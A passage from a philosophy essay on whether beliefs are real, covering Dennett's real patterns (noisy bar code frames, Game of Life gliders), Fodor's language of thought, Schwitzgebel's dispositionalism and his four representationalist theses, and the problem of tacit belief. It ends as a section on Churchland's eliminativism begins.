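So bar code passes the test in frames A to E, though only just in E. In F the corrections alone take 900 bits, and adding the description of the bars makes the message slightly longer than the bit map. Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reports that the philosopher Tyler Millhouse illustrated the same gradual loss of compressibility with real image files. As he added more noise to a 65-kilobyte checkerboard image, the compressed files grew from 1 kilobyte to 19, 30, 46, 58 and finally 65.

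For Dennett a pattern is real if there is a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The existence of that description is a mathematical fact, but whether anyone notices the pattern depends on the observer. If someone cut the 900 bits of frame B into groups of four and wrote each group as a single character, the result would look random, because groups of four do not line up with bars of ten. The human eye finds the bars easily because it has cells that detect edges. Engel asks how belief can be an objective phenomenon, as Dennett claims, if it is visible only to someone who takes a particular stance. The example resolves part of this worry, since anyone who looks at the dots in the right way can see the bars in frame B, and the bars are there even when nobody does.

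People also differ in how much noise they will accept. Dennett imagines two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones uses bar code, as it appears in frame E, and accepts that he will be wrong a third of the time. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his much more complicated rule is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says that his pattern is more real. Jones points out that he bets more often, with less work, and is getting just as rich. Dennett thinks both patterns are real, and that folk psychology is like Jones's method because it makes mistakes but is quick and usually right. *Computational Mechanics*, a 1999 physics paper, credits Dennett as the first, as far as its authors knew, to put predictors that tolerate error at the centre of an explicit account of what patterns are.

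### From cells to a chess player

A printed frame doesn't change, so there is nothing to predict, and Dennett moved on to John Conway's Game of Life. The game has no players, only a grid of square cells, each on or off, and a clock that advances in ticks. Every cell has eight neighbours, and one rule determines its state at the next tick. If exactly two neighbours are on, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off.

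Suppose three cells in a horizontal line are on and all the others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each, so they come on. The line is now vertical, and at the next tick it becomes horizontal again. By applying the rule to each cell, anyone can predict exactly how this or any other arrangement will change. This is the physical stance, in a world where the physics is completely known and nothing is hidden.

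A glider is a group of five cells that moves across the grid, returning to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. A bit map of a 100 by 100 grid takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only a single glider, 18 bits are enough to describe it, 14 for the glider's position and 4 for its direction and current shape. Anyone with these 18 bits can work out that after forty ticks the glider will be ten cells further along its diagonal, without calculating what any cell does in between.

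This is like taking the design stance, and it comes with a new list of things that exist, including gliders, which move even though cells never do. A larger object called an eater can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Such predictions hold only if nothing interferes, since stray debris can break a glider or an eater. Fodor defended psychological generalisations that carry the same kind of proviso by comparing them with those of geology.

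One could in principle build a general-purpose computer out of gliders and eaters. Dennett cites the writer William Poundstone's calculation that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would need about 10 trillion cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be 3 kilometres across. The computer could run any program, including one that plays chess against itself. Somebody who knew nothing of this would see only flickering dots. She could still predict them by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. But if she guessed that she was watching a computer play chess, and worked out which arrangements of dots stood for which moves, she could work out White's best move and predict the stream of gliders that would encode it.

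The example shows that a complete physical description of a system can leave out something true and useful about it, but not that a system can have beliefs without inner symbols, because this chess player has them. Dennett says there is a level of "symbols and machine states" between the gliders and the chess moves, and Fodor could reply that the beliefs are at that level.

### How a sharp pattern can come from a messy process

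Dennett thought that Fodor was relying on one picture of where patterns come from, in which a hidden process contains the pattern in pure form and various accidents blur it on the way to the surface. The frames were made this way. Dennett's program contains an instruction to print ten black dots and ten white ones, and the noise is added afterwards. Fodor expects the same of people, with clean sentences of Mentalese behind their slips, distractions and half-finished actions. Dennett imagined an instrument, the "syntactoscope", that could read the shapes of these sentences. If Fodor were right, it would show the pattern of a person's beliefs more clearly than her behaviour does.

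But an orderly pattern can also be the combined effect of many small processes, none of which has that order. Dennett thought this was common wherever selection has favoured a good design. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics, though the bird has no representation of them. Evolution and learning could likewise have led a brain to follow good rules of thought without having the rules written down inside it. Dennett quotes the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who thought it would be absurd to take Aristotle's account of practical reasoning as a description of actual mental processes. She found the account interesting because it describes "an order which is there" whenever people act with intentions.

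To show that this was possible, Dennett made a second set of frames. He scattered black dots around five evenly spaced centres, more densely near each centre, which gave five grey smudges. Then he repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. Three dots taken at random have a black majority about 90 per cent of the time in a column that is 80 per cent black, but only about 10 per cent of the time in a column that is 20 per cent black. Repeating the step therefore makes dark columns darker and pale columns paler, and edges appear between them. The result looks much like bar code, though he did not specify bars at any step.

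Dennett admitted that someone who looked closely could tell the two kinds of frame apart. In the first kind, the edges nearly always fall exactly at dots 10, 20 and 30, while in the second they are often off by a dot or so. But he argued that a person who only wants to describe or predict the dots can reasonably treat both as bar code.

Dennett thought that language does with beliefs what the voting did in the frames. Suppose the woman on the couch remembers buying beer on Friday, vaguely feels that her roommate had friends round, and is slightly more inclined to try the fridge than the shop. If somebody asks her whether there is beer in the fridge, she has to say yes, no or "I think so", and any of these answers is tidier than the state that led to it. Dennett used the word "opinion" only for a commitment that someone makes in words. He held that only language users have opinions, whereas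 anything that the intentional stance predicts well has beliefs. According to Wallace, opinions are much more finely grained than beliefs, and the extra detail is sometimes only an effect of the sharp distinctions that language requires. A dog that runs to its bowl at six o'clock believes that it is about to be fed, but there may be no answer to whether it believes that dinner, food or meat is coming.

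The second set of frames is a good reply to Fodor's argument from success, because the visible pattern alone does not show which kind of process made it. It is a weaker reply to his argument from reasoning. The frames show how edges can form without anyone drawing them, but a brain has to get from the thought that the beer is in the fridge or the cellar, and the sight of an empty fridge, to a trip to the cellar. Fodor proposed a mechanism for this, while Dennett offered only the general idea that selection favours systems that behave as if they reasoned well.

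### Whether too many patterns are real

The compression test is easy to pass. Frame D, which has 1 per cent noise, can be described as a set of bars that all begin one dot too far to the right. Even without the noise, this description gives the wrong colour for nine dots in each row. With the noise, about 97 of the 900 dots need correcting, which takes about 444 bits, less than half the length of the bit map. By Dennett's definition the misplaced bars are therefore a real pattern too, and so are bars that are slightly too wide. If beliefs are real only in this sense, a realist may feel that Dennett has conceded little.

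Dennett did rule out one kind of cheating. Someone might claim to describe frame F in a single letter, by sending "F" to a friend who has a copy of all six frames. But the code has to work for frames in general, and naming every possible frame of 900 dots would take names of 900 bits. As for the many patterns that remain, he was content to let Jones and Brown each keep his own. (He accepted that two observers might in the same way find different beliefs in one person.)

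One could instead rank the patterns by the length of their descriptions. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, adds the bits in a model to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. His example is the string 0110111001101110. The model "repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits, if one ignores the instruction to repeat, and gets ten digits wrong. If each mistake takes one bit to correct, which is a simplification, the total is 12. The model "repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and makes two mistakes, for a total of 10. Copying the string takes 16. Under the rule of minimum description length, the second model is the best of the three because it has the lowest total. (Repeating 01101110 twice would be better still, since it takes 8 bits and makes no mistakes.) By the same rule, the true bars in frame D rank above the misplaced ones, because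 they need 73 bits of corrections rather than 444. The rule has to be applied to a list of candidates, because no general procedure can compute the shortest possible description of a string.

James Ladyman and Don Ross, two philosophers of science, wanted a criterion that depended less on what human observers find useful. As Wallace summarises their amendment, a pattern is real if it makes information compressible from some physically possible perspective. Human eyesight and patience no longer matter, but a pattern that no possible observer could exploit does not count. Millhouse's criterion is stricter in another way, because it treats a pattern as less real the more complicated the interpretation needed to find it. With a long enough table, a person could match the successive states of a rock to the moves of a chess game, but all the information about the game would come from the table.

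Wallace's version, which he calls Dennett's Criterion, makes a pattern's reality depend on how well theories that include it explain and predict. He used it earlier in *Everett and Structure*, where he argued that physicists have the same sort of evidence for "quasi-particles" (collective vibrations in a crystal) as for ordinary particles. He is less satisfied with it in his recent chapter, where he asks what the word "real" adds, since a scientist who calls her useful patterns real does nothing differently from one who simply uses them. He also asks how two people who favoured slightly different criteria could settle their disagreement.

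He thinks the problem can be solved by looking at how the theories are related, and his example is a box of fluid. A full description of its atoms takes about 6 × 10²⁴ numbers, while a description of the fluid takes a few smooth functions for quantities such as density and temperature. Given some assumptions, physicists can derive the equations for the fluid from those for the atoms, so they know the fluid has regular behaviour of its own that anyone can study without following the atoms. This is a mathematical result, and only the choice of words to describe it is a matter of convenience.

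Other fields have taken up the idea. Penguin's *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), the first book devoted to it, covers physics, biological species and the measurement of welfare. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) treat linguistic structures as real patterns that help to explain both brains and language models.

The case for the reality of beliefs is weaker than the case for fluids, because nobody has derived folk psychology from a theory of neurons. Wallace says that scientists have at most suggestive fragments of a reduction of thought to physics, and he offers his ideas outside physics only tentatively. The case for beliefs therefore still rests on how much we can predict by attributing them, and how little effort that takes. By that measure they do far better than most of the patterns that pass Dennett's test, which is a better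 reason to take them seriously than passing the test itself.

### Whether ascribing beliefs requires assuming rationality

An observer who takes the intentional stance begins by treating the system as rational. Since nobody is perfectly rational, it may seem that ascribing beliefs always involves some idealisation, and that there is no plain fact about what a person believes. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, deny that the observer has to begin by assuming rationality. They consider several principles that they find in Dennett, including that an observer must ascribe mostly true beliefs, that the beliefs must mostly be consistent, and that whoever believes something must also believe whatever follows from it.

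Dennett used evolution to defend the principle about truth. If explorers found creatures on a distant planet and had reason to think natural selection had shaped them, they could expect the creatures to respond appropriately to common events around them, because a capacity for mostly false beliefs would have no survival value. Fodor and Lepore reply that a species can survive without owing its survival to every one of its traits. Natural selection has shaped sheep, and sheep are stupid, but it doesn't follow that sheep were selected for stupidity. More importantly, if evolution did make people's beliefs mostly true, then it is a fact about people that their beliefs are mostly true. This would support realism about beliefs and give no reason to think that beliefs depend on interpretation.

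Dennett also suggested that a set of mostly false states should not be called beliefs. Fodor and Lepore answer by inventing "shmeliefs", which have the same causes, effects and contents as beliefs but need not be mostly true. If the word "belief" applies only to states that are mostly true, perhaps people have shmeliefs instead, and psychology can continue as before.

Dennett also argued that an observer must assume a system will draw the consequences of its beliefs. Otherwise she cannot rule out that it will do something utterly stupid, and then she can predict nothing. Fodor and Lepore reply that she could predict a good deal even if people drew the obvious conclusion only 87 per cent of the time. She can even predict mistakes. Some chess players reliably fall for a knight fork, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, and an opponent who knows this about a player can set the trap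 without knowing what is wrong with his planning. Similarly, everyone can predict that the Moon will look larger to people when it is near the horizon, though psychologists have not agreed on why. And a customer can expect her newspaper tomorrow without knowing why the delivery boy finds the job worth doing, because she relies on his intention to bring it and on the fact that people usually do what they intend.

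These cases refute the claim that prediction requires perfect rationality. Dennett hardly needs that claim, and in "Real Patterns" he allows that the chess player in the Game of Life may be far from perfectly rational. A defender of his view can say that a player's mistakes are predictable only if he is otherwise mostly sensible. The player who falls for forks still obeys the rules, tries to win, and will save his queen rather than his rook once he sees the fork. If he did none of these things, nobody would have grounds for saying that he had fallen for a fork rather than lost on purpose or moved pieces at random.

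Fodor and Lepore anticipate the appeal to a background and complain that nobody has argued for it. They think an observer needs only laws to predict behaviour. If one mental state reliably leads to another, she can predict the second from the first, whether or not the step is sensible. On this view it is a law that people tend to do what they believe will get them what they want. The law happens to describe rational behaviour, but the observer relies on it because it is true of people, as she relies on the law about the Moon. They compare her to sailors who know that the summer wind on the Atlantic coast of the United States blows south-west in fair weather, without knowing why. The comparison is awkward for Fodor's own argument from success, because a sailor's good record is no evidence that she is right about what causes the wind.

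The appeal to laws also assumes that the observer knows which state the person is in. Before the customer can rely on the boy's intention to deliver the paper, she needs a reason to ascribe that intention to him rather than another. Dennett would ascribe it because it makes the best sense of what the boy does, which again assumes that the boy is rational. Fodor needs to fix what a mental state is about without asking what would make sense, and he hoped to do this through the causal links between symbols and the world. If that theory of meaning works, he can drop the assumption of rationality altogether, but otherwise he still has to explain why the boy's inner state is an intention to deliver a newspaper.

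## Dispositionalism, and whether each belief must be stored separately

An observer can also ascribe beliefs without assuming rationality or a theory of inner symbols. People have a rough idea of what to expect from someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. She goes to the fridge when she wants a beer, says yes if her roommate asks whether there is any, and is surprised if she opens the door and finds none. For a dispositionalist, having the belief just is having these dispositions. Schwitzgebel worked out a detailed version of this view, starting from Ryle's, in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*.

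### Belief as a profile of dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do something in certain circumstances. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Schwitzgebel counts dispositions to feel and to think as well as to behave, so the woman's tendency to conclude that there is beer in the house counts too. Together these tendencies form a stereotype, and she has the belief to the extent that she fits it.

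Some people fit only part of the stereotype for a belief. Suppose a man reads an email saying that a bridge on his route is closed. The next day he drives towards the bridge as usual and remembers the email only as he gets close. It is hard to say whether he believed, when he set off, that the bridge was closed. Schwitzgebel calls this in-between believing, and he holds that a description of what the man was and wasn't disposed to do leaves no further fact to discover about whether he believed it.

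The stereotype includes nothing about what goes on inside the believer. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, contrasts his view with those that require a stored content or some other "deep" structure. He accepts that some mechanism in the brain produces the dispositions, and that it may well use representations. But on his view, someone with the same dispositions would have the same belief, whatever mechanism produced them.

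Dispositionalism grew out of behaviourism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections that behaviourists never fully answered. The first, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm, is that how a belief affects someone's behaviour depends on her desires and other beliefs, so a definition of the belief by behaviour has to mention the mental states it was supposed to eliminate. The second is that people can hide what they believe. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to act as though he approved of them.

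Schwitzgebel can answer both objections. He isn't trying to define beliefs without mentioning the mind, so his account allows one part of a person's profile to depend on others. Owens (2014), who defends a similar view, treats desires and character traits as dispositions too. The Muscovite would still feel horror at the news of another arrest, draw his own conclusions about the men who ordered it, and speak up if it were safe. Such claims hold only "all else being equal", but Fodor defended the generalisations of folk psychology with the same proviso.

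Schwitzgebel's view may sound like Dennett's, and he borrows Dennett's phrase "real pattern" for what a belief report captures. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, quotes a passage in which Dennett calls folk psychology "a sort of logical behaviorism". On this account, to believe something is to be disposed to behave as would be rational given one's other beliefs and desires. Dennett saw no vicious circle in explaining a belief by mentioning other beliefs, because chemists also explain the valence of one element by mentioning the valences of others, and the whole system still makes testable predictions.

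Dennett and Schwitzgebel pick out the dispositions differently. Dennett asks what it would be rational for someone with the belief to do, whereas Schwitzgebel asks what people expect of such a believer, including reactions that reason does not require. For example, a man who is afraid of spiders and believes there is one in the bath will probably shudder. Schwitzgebel also gives weight to conscious experience. A chess computer that protects its queen meets all of Dennett's requirements for a believer, but if it feels nothing when it loses the queen, it fits only part of Schwitzgebel's stereotype.

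### The four theses

Schwitzgebel's target is a view he calls industrial-strength representationalism, after Dennett's label for Fodor. He ascribes it to Fodor and to two of Fodor's present-day defenders, Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. As Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, states it, the view consists of four theses:

- **Presence.** In standard cases, someone who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind.
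- **Discreteness.** In standard cases, that representation is either there or not there. It is never 23 per cent present, except perhaps briefly or in rare cases.
- **Kinematics.** Rational actions arise when beliefs and desires interact causally because of their contents, or because of features of syntax or architecture that go with those contents. Rational inferences arise from beliefs in the same way.
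- **Specificity.** A rational action or inference arises from the retrieval of particular representations, as opposed to others with closely related contents.

Fodor never listed these theses, but they fit his theory well. Aydede states Fodor's claim about attitudes with an "if and only if", so the claim implies Presence in all cases, not just standard ones. Discreteness is natural if a belief is a sentence in a box. Kinematics is a fair summary of how Fodor thought beliefs and desires lead to action.

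The mechanism he proposed works by comparing shapes, so it needs particular strings, and strings with nearly the same meaning cannot replace them. In the example of the trip to the fridge, a device detected that a string in the desire box had the same shape as part of a string in the belief box. If one string had been about beer and the other about a particular brand of beer, the shapes would not have matched, and the device would have needed another belief to connect them.

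When Schwitzgebel first published the theses in 2019, he invited readers to show where Fodor, Quilty-Dunn or Mandelbaum had rejected them. Mandelbaum replied that the description was fair, but that he would adjust Kinematics and Specificity. He was not sure that desires exist, because he thought beliefs might cause action by themselves, and he thought rational action could come about in many ways. Schwitzgebel had said that representationalists could accept all four theses, allow that the underlying representations might be very unlike "there's beer in the fridge", or look for a position in between. Mandelbaum was inclined to accept the theses. So they are not a caricature, though few representationalists need to accept all of them.

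### The chess program's queen

Dennett had attacked the idea behind Presence long before. He reported that a designer of chess programs said a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful to an opponent, who can plan to chase the queen. But no line of the program means that the queen should come out early.

This could happen if, for example, the program gives a position one point for every square that its pieces can move to. At the start of the game its queen can't move, but on an open board a queen can reach as many as 27 squares. A program that chooses the moves with the highest scores will therefore tend to bring its queen out as soon as it can. If the designer searched the code for the mistaken belief, he or she would find only a rule about counting squares.

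Fodor replied that his theory had never required a symbol for every attitude that an observer might usefully ascribe. It requires one in the core cases, where a thought occurs as an event in a mental process. If having the thought that P is one of the steps by which a system reaches a conclusion or an action, something in the system must represent P. The chess program never has the thought that it should get its queen out early, and no step in its processing uses such a rule, so the rule needn't be written anywhere.

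The program works out what would follow from each move by calculating over descriptions of actual and possible board positions. These descriptions have to be explicit, or Fodor's theory would be false of the program. The queen habit, by contrast, is more like the built-in rule for "or" in the machine that inferred that the beer was in the cellar.

This is a good answer to the example, and it shows that a critic could refute Fodor by finding a thought that takes part in reasoning although nothing in the thinker represents its content. But Fodor has had to concede that the program's attitude to its queen explains much of its play without being represented. If most human beliefs were like that attitude, his theory would be true only of calculation and a few explicit thoughts, and most of folk psychology would have to be true for some other reason. How much he has conceded therefore depends on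 how many beliefs are core cases.

### How many beers Cynthia believes in

Schwitzgebel's woman on the couch, Cynthia, believes there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, fewer than 102, and so on without end. She would immediately agree to any of these and be astonished to find one false. But her finite brain can't contain a separate representation for each.

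Representationalists noticed this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, and answered it by distinguishing core from tacit beliefs. Core beliefs are those the believer has explicitly stored, and tacit beliefs are those whose content she could quickly derive from what she has stored. If Cynthia has stored "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", she can quickly derive that there are fewer than five, or fewer than a million. If she also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer, she can derive that there is cheap beer in the fridge.

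Schwitzgebel objects that this makes core beliefs very rare. He imagines that Cynthia's beliefs about her beer can specify nine features, such as its location, brand, price, number and container, and that she could describe each feature in ten ways that she would accept together. For location, these might include "in the door", "in the fridge" and "in the usual place". This gives a billion (10⁹) combinations. Storing even one per cent of them would require ten million representations of a few bottles of beer, and a much smaller figure would make the same point. If nearly all beliefs are tacit, then Presence describes an unusual case, although it was supposed to describe the standard one.

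Revising Presence to say that someone believes that P when she has stored something from which she can quickly derive P would count too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 if and only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can work out in a second or two that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Yet before doing the sum, most people who know the rule did not believe this about 112, but were only disposed to come to believe it. They might have read past 112 in a list of multiples of 3, whereas someone who already believed that it was not divisible by 3 would have been surprised to see it there.

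Contradictions make matters worse. Suppose that Cynthia's belief box contains both F, that the beer is in the fridge, and ¬F, that it isn't, perhaps because she stored them on different days. Let M be that the Moon is made of cheese. Logic allows her to derive M in two steps:

1. F, therefore F ∨ M. (If F is true, then "F or M" is true as well.)
2. F ∨ M and ¬F, therefore M. (This is the rule that led to the cellar.)

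The same two steps would work for any proposition at all, so she would tacitly believe everything.

The Moon case is easier to answer. People don't actually add "or the Moon is made of cheese" to their beliefs, and a representationalist can count only the steps that people take automatically, which also excludes the sum about 112. But the definition now says that Cynthia tacitly believes something if she would arrive at it immediately and effortlessly when asked, and that is a disposition. So the representationalist ends up with an account on which a few beliefs are stored sentences and the rest are dispositions to think certain things.

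Tacit beliefs are also hard to reconcile with Fodor's answer to the chess example. If a content has to be represented before it can cause anything as a thought, a tacit belief has no effects until the believer derives it. Suppose Cynthia tells a friend not to bring more beer because there is room for only two more bottles. She may have derived that belief a moment earlier, so that it was no longer tacit when she spoke. But when she sets out for the kitchen without wondering whether the floor will hold her, she seems to rely on the floor being solid without deriving anything.

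### Whether anyone could test what is stored

Schwitzgebel's sharpest objection is that the distinction between core and tacit beliefs makes no detectable difference. If the distinction is real, either Cynthia has stored that there is beer in the fridge and can derive that there is Lucky Lager there, or the reverse, or she has stored both, or she has stored neither and derives them from something else. He finds no support in cognitive science for dividing her beliefs this way.

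Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think this is an ordinary empirical question. Drawing an inference takes time, so if someone has stored that there are eight planets, but not that there are fewer than 127, she should be quicker to judge the first true than the second. If she lacks a concept that a sentence uses, she won't be able to judge the sentence until she has learned the concept.

Schwitzgebel doubts that response times would help, because sentences differ in how long they take to read and how hard they are to understand. The planets example does have this problem, since "fewer than 127" involves a comparison that "eight" does not. But an experimenter could keep the questions fixed and vary what people had learned. She might tell one group that there is Lucky Lager in the fridge door and another that there is beer in the fridge, and later ask both groups the same two questions. If each group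 were faster on what it had been told, differences between the questions could not explain the result.

So the distinction is more testable than Schwitzgebel suggests. But the experiment would work best for something that people had recently learned in words, and it might show only that they remembered the wording. Cynthia put the bottles in the door herself, so she didn't learn where they were from a sentence. A difference in speed would also come in degrees, so it wouldn't establish a sharp line between what is stored and what is not without further argument.

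### Which belief sent her to the kitchen

Schwitzgebel raises another difficulty, which he calls the Problem of Causal Specification. It is more damaging to Fodor than the problem of tacit belief, because it concerns the core cases that Fodor's reply to Dennett was meant to protect.

Schwitzgebel thinks Kinematics and Specificity have an absurd consequence. If they are true, then when Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, particular representations caused her to do it. One candidate is that there is beer in the fridge. Others are that there is Lucky Lager in the door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the usual place, and that there is probably some beer left unless her roommate finished it this afternoon. There must then be a fact about whether the cause was exactly one of the billion candidates, or exactly two, or exactly 814,406. Schwitzgebel compares this to asking which single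 sentence gives the true cause of the First World War, when historians can describe its causes in many ways and at many levels of detail.

He adds that with a good enough brain scanner, a representationalist would have to correct people who said that Cynthia went to the kitchen because she believed there was beer in the fridge. "Wrong!" the scientist would say. "She believed there was Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door." This part of the argument is weak. Someone who says that a stone broke a window isn't wrong just because the stone was flint. If the representation that caused Cynthia to get up was about Lucky Lager, the everyday explanation is still true, because it describes the same cause less specifically.

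It is also not absurd in general for there to be an exact answer that people don't know. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment, reported by Jerome Bruner and colleagues in 1956, in which people sorted playing cards. Those told to pick out the spades and clubs were faster and made fewer mistakes than those told to pick out the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, even though these are the same cards. The representationalist can explain the difference by the form of what each group had in mind, since the harder instruction contains two negations. A dispositionalist would have to say that one group was disposed to sort quickly and the other slowly, which only repeats the result.

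In this case, it matters which of two equivalent contents a person is using. But the experimenter had just given the sorters an instruction in words, and they had to keep it in mind throughout the task. An instruction kept in mind this way is what Fodor meant by a thought that occurs as an event in a mental process. The sorting task gives little reason to suppose that Cynthia had any one sentence in mind when she got up, and she may have been thinking about the film.

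### Maps instead of sentences

A representationalist can avoid choosing among a billion sentences by saying that Cynthia used a single, richer representation, such as a map of her kitchen with the bottles marked in the fridge door. Each sentence would then partly describe what the map shows. This also helps explain tacit belief, since one map can underlie many beliefs about the bottles.

Maps have weaknesses too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a sentence can say there are some lakes east of the mountain without saying how many or what shape, which is hard to do on a map. It is also hard to see how one map could contain inconsistent beliefs. Two maps could, but then the mind needs some way of relating them. A map may also show more than its owner believes. If a map includes a triangle, one can derive that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but someone who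 knows no geometry does not believe this.

Schwitzgebel's main doubt is about how such a map could cause behavior. Cynthia also believes that there is ketchup in the fridge, that her roommate loves ketchup, that the fridge is near the kitchen table, that the table came from Ikea and that the nearest Ikea is thirty miles away. If each of these beliefs has its own representation, there are again too many representations. If everything she believes is on one enormous map, the same map is involved in whatever she does, so it can't explain why she went to the kitchen and not to Ikea. She also couldn't keep the whole map in mind at once. If she used only part of it, we have to say which part, and the original problem returns.

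A driver who looks at a road map to find the next turning uses the area around the junction. There may be no exact line between what he used and what he ignored, but the map still played a part in his turning left. In the same way, a map in Cynthia's head could help cause her to go to the kitchen even if there were no exact answer to which of its contents were involved. This gives a causal role to something with content, so it keeps much of what Fodor wanted from Kinematics. It doesn't preserve Specificity, and it preserves Presence only in the sense that what she believes is somewhere on the map.

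Schwitzgebel (2022) thinks representationalists face a dilemma. They might say that Cynthia has stored a representation of beer in the fridge whenever she has the dispositions of someone who believes it, but then they are dispositionalists using a misleading word. Otherwise they have to require something more definite in the head, and whether their view is true depends on what cognitive scientists find. This is right, but what they require need not be sentences. Someone who says that Cynthia has a map predicts that changing one of her beliefs about the bottles will change others without any extra thought. That is a definite claim about her mind and may be false, but it does not imply a separate structure for each belief.

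### Fading and conflicting beliefs

The view that each belief is stored separately has to account for cases like that of the man who forgot the bridge was closed. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that Schwitzgebel takes the belief box too literally, since the metaphor was never a theory of memory. They think people store beliefs in separate fragments, which may contradict one another and become available in different circumstances. On their view, the man had stored the belief that the bridge was closed but did not retrieve it on the morning of his drive.

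They also cite the philosopher David Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north and south, that a nearby railway ran east and west, and that the two were parallel. He could hold all three beliefs as long as he didn't use them together. Fragments also help with the argument about the Moon, since F and ¬F do no harm if they are stored separately and no process combines them.

Fragments do not obviously help with forgetting. Ludwig's lecture slides *Dispositionalism, Yay!*, named after Schwitzgebel's chapter, describe Schwitzgebel's example of a student who learns that the Chinese philosopher Mengzi debated Gaozi. She gradually forgets this over the decades, until she sincerely says that she has no idea. A representationalist can say that the representation remained but became harder to retrieve. Someone who cannot recall a name may still recognise it in a list, which is good evidence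 that a memory can survive when one way of retrieving it fails. But unless people never lose any representations, this one must have disappeared at some point, and it would be strange if she had believed the claim until then, years after she could no longer say anything about it.

The reply therefore defends Discreteness as a claim about memory, not belief. Storage could be all-or-nothing even if belief, in the ordinary sense, faded gradually. Ludwig asks how different a person with conflicting fragments is from one with conflicting dispositions. They hardly differ as far as the man's behaviour that morning goes, but the representationalist has the advantage of being able to explain what changed when the man remembered the email.

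Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue for this advantage more generally. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it, and someone disposed to go to the fridge gets up only when some event triggers the disposition. They think this event must be the activation of a representation, and that a dispositionalist who agrees is left with an explanation that relies entirely on representations. They also cite experiments on how people form and keep beliefs. Schwitzgebel can accept that some inner event prompted Cynthia to act, since he has never denied that there is a mechanism. But he denies that the event has to be the activation of a representation with the content people cite when explaining what she did.

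### Which of the theses survive

Specificity has the least support of the four. It is plausible for someone following an instruction or working through an argument in words, but there is no good reason to believe it of Cynthia. If Presence is true of any beliefs, it is only those that take part in explicit reasoning, and it is false of the standard case. Fodor restricted it in roughly this way in his reply to Dennett. Discreteness may be true of memory. Kinematics is defensible if it means that inner states with contents help to cause what people do. If it means that the causes have the same contents as the beliefs people cite, it is no better supported than Specificity.

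This leaves room for a good deal of Fodor's psychology. Schwitzgebel (2016) wrote that he would immediately abandon dispositionalism if scientists ever found the structure that a person has when she believes that her daughter is at school. Three years later he wrote instead that sentences in a language of thought might produce the dispositions, but that philosophers still should not define belief as having such sentences. The later position is safer because no discovery about the brain could refute it, but for the same reason it gives him no argument against Fodor's hypothesis about how people think. It is a proposal about what the word "belief" should mean, and he defends it by saying that people who ascribe beliefs care about how someone will act and react.

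Devin Curry, another philosopher, suggested that the beliefs of folk psychology could be patterns in Dennett's sense, whatever produces them, and that cognitive scientists might also find inner states that satisfy all four theses. Such states might produce some of the patterns, and quite different mechanisms might produce others. Schwitzgebel and Mandelbaum both found this reasonable. Mandelbaum said that he did not much care how to define belief, and wanted to know whether anything in cognitive science resembles everyday beliefs closely enough to explain why folk psychology works.

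*The Nature of Belief*, the Oxford collection that contains Schwitzgebel's chapter, came out in April 2026, and its contributors have not settled whether each belief must be stored separately. Its chapter *Lack of Attitude* criticises both sides for treating beliefs as lasting states, and proposes that belief reports are simplified models of a person's unconscious dispositions. Another contributor holds that believing something means representing it as true by committing oneself to its truth. This account distinguishes believing from imagining, but does not specify which contents a believer has to store.

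Schwitzgebel and Mandelbaum still disagree about how much of the mind works as Fodor said. Schwitzgebel accepts that a conscious thought that there is beer in the fridge may involve a representation with just that content, and Mandelbaum accepts that much of perception works in some other way. Schwitzgebel has called their remaining disagreement partly "a matter of proportion". He expects the language of thought to account for few beliefs, while Mandelbaum sees signs of it almost everywhere, even in insects.

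## Eliminativism, and the argument that neural networks have no separate beliefs

Fodor thought that people have beliefs only if something in their heads has both the contents and the causal powers of beliefs. Eliminativists agree, but deny that anything does. Ramsey (1992), in *Belief and cognitive architecture*, notes that Fodor defended realism about beliefs by arguing that the mind processes symbols, while Ramsey and the philosopher Stephen Stich argued that certain neural networks support eliminativism.

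### Churchland's case against folk psychology

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, starts from the claim that folk psychology is a theory, with laws much like those of physics. Compare the following:

- If something has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, it accelerates at *f*/*m*.
- If someone fears that P, she wants it not to be the case that P.
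- If someone believes that P, and believes that if P then Q, then, barring confusion or distraction, she believes that Q.

The laws of folk psychology hold for any propositions P and Q and rely on logic, just as the law of physics holds for any numbers *m* and *f* and relies on arithmetic. Fodor would hardly object, since his own generalisation about wanting, believing and trying has the same form.

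But theories can be false, and Churchland thinks this one probably is. It has almost nothing to say about mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, or how a fielder runs to where a ball will land. It also has trouble with learning. If learning means acquiring and storing beliefs, then folk psychology can't explain how infants learn to form beliefs in the first place. (Fodor could reply that infants already think in an inner language.)

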